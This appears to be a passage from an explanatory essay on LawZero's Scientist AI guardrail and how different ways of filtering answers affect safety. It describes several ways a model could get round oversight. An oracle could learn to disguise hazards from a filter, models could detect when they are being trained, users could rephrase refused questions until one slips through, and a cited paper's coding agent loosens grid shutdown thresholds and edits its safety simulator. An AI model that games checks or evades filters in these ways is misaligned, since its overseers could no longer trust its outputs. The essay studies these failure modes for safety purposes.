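Leaving a harm out of H has the opposite effect. If H mentions poisonings but not bank runs, a forecast that starts a bank run passes the check. LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but the predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. Bengio thinks society should also set the threshold, according to how much risk of each kind of harm it will accept.

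#### When silence isn't safe

The rule compares the harm of answering with the harm of withholding the answer, so it works best when abstaining does little harm. Bengio and colleagues assume this and say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. A nurse who asks for the highest safe dose of a drug may harm a patient without an answer. If H covers only deliberate poisoning, the rule doesn't count harm to that patient. If H covers every death, the rule can count it, but the higher starting risk also makes it easier for an answer that helps a poisoner to pass, as the table above shows.

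Abstaining can also reveal the answer. A user with eight recipes for a toxin, one of which works, could ask about each. If the scaffold reports that seven will almost certainly fail and returns "noprediction" for the eighth, the user knows which one to try. The rule for single answers misses this harm because it subtracts any harm that would follow an abstention. The cumulative limit should catch it, since a system that abstains on every question reveals nothing by abstaining.

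One way to avoid the leak is to screen the questions instead of the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that another instance of the Scientist AI could filter out questions likely to lead to significant harm if answered, so the scaffold would refuse all eight recipes. They would also restrict and regulate access, let the public ask only in the factual form, and bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. But a safety inspector who wants to know whether a recipe is dangerous would get no answer either.

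Another difficulty arises when someone else might answer the same question. Suppose two companies' systems both know how to break a cipher, and each forecasts that the other will publish the method. Each might put the chance of harm at 30% if it publishes and 29% if it doesn't. The rise in log-odds is only about 0.05, so both guardrails release the method, and both forecasts come true. If each had expected the other to stay silent, both would have withheld it. The two counterfactual oracles had the same problem, which here affects the filter. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several predictors to future work.

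### Objections to the earlier harm bound

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note posted online in July 2026, criticises a theorem from Bengio and collaborators' 2025 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The theorem supports the cautious test described in the previous section. It shows that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by a finite set of well-supported theories. This holds at every moment as the data accumulate, even if the observations aren't independent.

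The theorem requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, with a prior probability above zero. The note points out that the bound otherwise gives no guarantee, not even an approximate one. It accepts that the theorem is sound and that the condition is openly stated. It objects that people could verify the condition only by establishing that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict harm, which the harm bound was supposed to spare them.

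No direct reply seems to have appeared, but the 2026 paper is relevant to the objection. Its safety bound compares the predictor with the posterior, not the real world, but its case for accuracy assumes that a correct model of the world is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length can express every known scientific model. This shows that a correct model could be written down, but not that a system with limited data and computation will give it much weight. The objection therefore still applies, but to the posterior. The new bound means that people are safe only if the posterior gives real hazards a high enough probability, and people can't easily check that it does.

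The note's other objection is that the trained system in LawZero's earlier proposal lacks goals only as long as nobody adds scaffold code that gives it some. Keeping such code away is "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact", and no theorem about training can guarantee it. The 2026 design includes a scaffold and requires its selection rules to be explicit and audited, but somebody still has to do the auditing. Bengio accepts the underlying point. He told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and that international agreements are needed as well as technical safety.

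*AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection. It would provide more trustworthy risk forecasts, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. For hazardous answers, an independent check would be most useful where the predictor's forecasts are weakest, because the guardrail has all the same gaps in knowledge as the predictor.

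### Tests so far

By late 2026, LawZero had published the argument and a list of proposed experiments, but apparently no test of the predictor or its guardrail. On 25 November 2026, its research page listed one experimental paper, on a different subject. The paper reports disturbing the internal activity of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while they processed a sentence. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which engineers commonly use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect whether it is being trained, which would matter for any safety argument that infers a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in training. The experiments did not test whether a Scientist AI would forecast harm accurately.

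Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, still described the system as under construction. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch. He also plans to retrain existing models on contextualized data with the new objective and measure whether they become more honest without losing ability. The mathematical guarantees apply only to predictors trained from scratch.

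The first product may therefore fall outside the theorem. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. Bengio expects early versions to be "scrappy" and says the mathematics probably won't apply to them, but argues they would still reduce the risk and gain time. The guardrail would then be judging answers written by a company's model, which may have goals of its own. Bengio warns that if such a model learned to anticipate the guardrail's decisions, it might find a loophole.

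## Which kinds of filtering keep the answerer indifferent

LawZero's guardrail can only release an answer or withhold it. Operators who find that too blunt could have the oracle write many answers and release the one with the lowest predicted harm, ask it for new drafts until one passes, or train it on the answers the filter rejects. All three keep obvious hazards from readers, but some give the oracle something to gain from what its answers cause.

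The methods also differ in how strongly they select, which can be measured in bits. One bit of selection halves the possibilities. A veto that passes half of the oracle's answers applies 1 bit, and a veto that passes 99% applies about 0.015. Choosing 1 of 1,024 candidates applies up to 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, but the average is a little lower. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limit of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for a choice among *n* candidates, using natural logarithms. For 1,024 candidates, this converts to 8.6 bits.

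Picking one of 2ᵏ candidate answers, which is *k* bits of selection, can multiply the chance of releasing any particular answer by at most 2ᵏ. If the oracle would write a certain manipulative message once in a billion answers, picking from 1,024 candidates releases it at most about once in a million times.

### From a veto to training

With a veto, the oracle writes one answer and the filter passes or blocks it. The oracle has no stake in the verdict as long as the verdict never affects its reward or training.

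Releasing the least hazardous of many candidates leaves the oracle indifferent under the same condition. The oracle would sometimes have written the released text anyway, so whether this process selects a text with a rare flaw depends on how often the oracle produces that flaw and how many candidates it writes. The scaffold, however, now selects texts for their predicted effects.

If the drafts are independent, rewriting until one passes releases the same mixture of answers that a veto would let through, but it always releases an answer eventually. Suppose every honest answer to the cipher question is hazardous, and the filter misses one such answer in a thousand. A veto would then leak a hazardous answer once in every thousand times the question is asked, while unlimited rewriting would leak one every time, after a thousand drafts on average. A limit of five drafts would keep the risk to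 about 0.5%.

Rewriting is more dangerous if the system tells the oracle why a draft failed. The oracle's task is then to write something that passes the filter, and if it earns reward for succeeding, it has the same motive to disguise hazards as an oracle whose reward includes a harm penalty.

Training on rejections creates that motive directly. It also has a lasting effect, because it changes the model's parameters and so affects its answers to questions that the filter has never screened, whereas a veto affects only one answer. Bits of selection are a poorer guide to the effects of training than to those of a veto. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning had to move further from the original model than choosing the best of *n* answers did, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them.

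| Way of filtering | Selection | Does the oracle gain a stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto on one answer | 1 bit if half of answers pass | No, if verdicts never affect reward or training |
| Least hazardous of *n* candidates | Up to log₂ *n* bits | No, on the same condition, but the scaffold chooses texts for their effects |
| Rewriting until a draft passes | 10 bits if one draft in 1,024 passes, and no limit unless operators cap the drafts | Yes, if the oracle earns anything by passing |
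| Training on rejections | Accumulates with every update | Yes |

### How selection magnifies errors

A harm estimate is the real hazard plus some error. The candidate with the lowest estimate is therefore likely to be safer than average, but its estimate is also likely to be too low. Both effects grow with the number of candidates.

Suppose the true log-odds of harm vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter's errors have the same spread. If the filter vetoes the riskier-looking half, it typically understates the odds of harm for the answers that pass by a factor of about 1.8. If it instead picks the answer with the lowest of 1,024 estimates, the factor is about 10. Picking the lowest still reduces risk, because that answer's real odds of harm are about ten times lower than a typical candidate's, but the filter estimates them to be a hundred times lower.

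Better data allow more selection, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a judge that learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that, if the true values of answers follow a normal distribution, choosing with the judge's help can improve the average true value by at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

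where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, *K* is the amount of selection in natural-log units, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The quantity *pM* is roughly the number of comparisons that bear on the question. With 500 of them, the limit stops rising at about 10 bits. Each further bit of useful selection requires about twice as much data, so 20 bits would take more than 500,000 relevant comparisons. An operator with only 20 could justify about 5.4 bits, or a choice among some 40 candidates.

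Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth. They trained much smaller judges on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest judge, the best true score grew with the square root of log *M*. This curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. The comparisons concerned general quality, and examples of real harm are much scarcer.

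These calculations assume that very large errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated choices among up to 65,536 candidates and found that, when errors were normally distributed, the true value of the chosen candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are fairly common, are dangerous because one huge error can decide the choice. A blind spot in a hazard filter works the same way. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a hazard in a form that gets a lower harm estimate than any other draft. A single unfiltered answer contains the hazard 0.1% of the time, and an answer that passes a veto that rejects half of all drafts contains it 0.2% of the time. The least hazardous-looking of 1,024 drafts contains it 64% of the time.

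In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), random behaviour is safe, but a very capable agent that pursues an imperfect goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an impractical amount of information about what they want. In the paper's example, a coding agent that must reduce outages on an electricity grid and pass safety simulations loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator. "Lowest predicted harm" is also an imperfect goal about outcomes, and a scaffold that searched hard enough for answers that meet it could find similar loopholes.

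Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for some imperfect goal, some limited amount of optimisation does better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't specify the right amount for the goal an operator has.

### How verdicts get back into training

An oracle that starts with no stake in the filter's verdicts can acquire one through ordinary engineering decisions.

Training a model to avoid answers the filter rejected plainly penalises those answers. Deleting them from the training data is less obviously a problem, but it also favours answers that get past the filter. Suppose engineers train each new model on its predecessor's released answers, and each model reproduces the mixture it learned from. One in ten of the first model's hazardous answers is disguised, and the filter blocks 90% of the obvious hazards but only 10% of the disguised ones. Disguised hazards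 then make up 50% of the hazards that reach readers from the first model, 90% from the second and 99% from the third. Far fewer hazards get through in total, but the filter would catch only about one in ten of those that remain, although no model gained anything by disguising them.

In LawZero's design, refusals could enter a later model's training only as ordinary records. The next model would treat "The scaffold withheld this answer in May" as a fact to explain rather than an example to avoid. Keeping the withheld answers alongside the released ones would prevent the drift in the example. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and they think data is very unlikely to be selected that way by accident. A filter that decides which records survive makes that more likely.

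**Versions chosen by rejection rate.** Engineers who save 16 versions of a model might release the one whose answers the filter rejects least often. That version may write fewer hazards, or it may write hazards the filter misses. In the Scientist AI, the network that writes the answers also supplies the harm forecasts, so the version that most underestimates harm would tend to have the lowest rejection rate. The engineers would then be selecting for a fault that must be rare for the safety argument to hold.

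The damage from one such choice is limited. If each version has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chosen version has at most a 16-in-a-million chance, however badly the engineers choose. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses an analogy to explain why training on a detector is worse than selecting with one. Selecting is like looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase, where the first to succeed does speak French. Training is like putting up a poster that offers £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain phrase in French. The prize gives people who speak no French a reason to look the phrase up with ChatGPT, so the test no longer distinguishes them from French speakers.

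Even a detector that engineers haven't trained on helps little when aligned models are rare. In the post's example, 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely as the others to pass, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that engineers should train on some measures of alignment and keep others in reserve, because what they don't train on determines how well they can still measure alignment. A hazard filter belongs in reserve because operators rely on its verdicts after training ends, and retraining until the rejection rate falls amounts to training on it.

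When operators rephrase a refused question and ask it again, they are rewriting by hand. If the filter wrongly passes 1% of hazardous answers, and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, at least one of a hundred wordings will succeed 63% of the time. The operators may mean no harm and simply think the filter misunderstood them. Rephrasing gives a myopic oracle no stake in the outcome, because each question is a separate episode. But if operators save the wordings that worked and use them as templates, the selection carries over to later questions, much as it does in training.

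### LawZero's two rules and the safest forecast

LawZero bans training signals based on consequences, including predicted consequences such as harm estimates. The ban therefore rules out training the answerer on rejections and choosing between its versions by rejection rate.

The second rule governs deployment and requires the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include accuracy on fixed data, fixed test suites and the predictor's own harm forecasts, so the scaffold could legitimately veto an answer, choose among candidates or allow a capped number of rewrites. Bengio and colleagues recommend judging a learned component that decides which tools to consult by whether it improves the predictor's accuracy, not by whether it achieves some effect in the world. By the same reasoning, a learned component that writes candidate answers should not be rewarded for passing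 the filter.

The deployment rule limits how the scaffold chooses but not how much selection it applies. For example, the rule lets the scaffold publish the least harmful of several self-consistent forecasts. In the bank-run case, the scaffold chooses among three forecasts, which is at most 1.6 bits of selection. In the random-walk case, every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is self-consistent, so with two decimal places the scaffold chooses among 51 forecasts at each step, which is up to 5.7 bits.

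Suppose the designers define harm as the marker ending up to the left of 0. The scaffold would publish 0.75 at every step, and after 100 steps the marker would be about 50 places to the right on average. Every forecast would be accurate and the predictor would remain indifferent, but the scaffold would have steered the marker. An auditor could see this in the code, although "publish the less harmful forecast" sounds much weaker than steering the marker. LawZero's safety theorem covers only a scaffold that releases or withholds answers, so a scaffold that searches among thousands of candidates would need its own safety argument.

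### What a refusal tells the reader

Armstrong and O'Rourke count a blank as one of the answers on a low-bandwidth oracle's list, and a refusal also conveys information. If one question in a thousand has a hazardous answer and the filter refuses only those questions, a refusal carries about 10 bits. A poisoner who receives one learns which line of enquiry to pursue by other means.

Operators could blur this signal by also refusing some harmless questions at random. If they refused 1% of them, a million questions would produce about 10,000 unnecessary refusals and 1,000 necessary ones, so only about 9% of refusals would concern a real hazard. Some of the unnecessary refusals would go to people like the nurse who needs a safe dose.

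A low rate gives little protection against someone who already has a short list. Suppose the user has eight recipes for a toxin, one of which works, and the filter always refuses to assess that one. The user then picks one of the refused recipes at random.

| Harmless questions refused at random | Chance that the user picks the working recipe |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 71% |
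| 50% | 25% |
| All | 12.5% |

To reduce the chance to 25%, the operators would have to refuse half of the harmless questions. They would also have to make each random refusal permanent. Otherwise the user could keep asking until only the working recipe was still refused. Rephrasing would have the same effect unless the system recognised that the question was the same.

Random refusals don't affect the oracle's indifference, because the draw doesn't depend on what the oracle writes. In a counterfactual oracle, erasure already hides some answers at random. If readers can't tell an erasure from a refusal, the erasures also obscure which questions were refused. But readers must not ask again after an erasure, so they would have to treat every missing answer as final. That would also stop them from rephrasing refused questions, but anyone whose harmless question was badly worded would lose a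 second chance.

### The classifier that plays chess

The ranking so far assumes a clear distinction between a predictor and the system that acts on its outputs. In an online discussion of the Scientist AI, one critic argued that this distinction is too sharp. One can easily train an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality, and it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves, with no change to the model. On this view, calling a system a mere predictor doesn't show that it is safe.

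DeepMind built almost exactly this when it trained a network to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each move. The program plays strongly without searching ahead. According to *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, the network sorts moves into 128 bands by their chance of winning. With a king and rook against a lone king, many moves fall in the top band, so the program can alternate between winning lines without ever delivering checkmate. The researchers let Stockfish finish some games. The program as a whole plays to win, but the classifier inside it can keep rating moves accurately while a won game drifts towards a draw.

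The reply to the critic is that the predictor's training is the same however people use its outputs. A dangerous agent chooses its outputs for what they will bring about, so it would answer differently if it expected people to respond differently. An oracle whose answers depend only on accuracy wouldn't, except when a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues accept the other half of the criticism, that a system can be agentic even when its predictor isn't.

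Counting bits of selection shows how much agency the surrounding system adds. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that always plays the top-rated one applies up to about 5 bits of selection per move, or about 200 over a 40-move game. A veto that passes 99% of answers applies about 0.015 bits per answer. The count leaves out selection within a single answer. If people ask for the program that would best control a robot and run whatever comes back, the answerer has done the search before the filter checks anything.

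The reply also depends on keeping the results out of training. If engineers retrained the chess classifier to favour moves that led to wins, its ratings would not depend on accuracy alone, and it would no longer be indifferent to the outcome of the game.
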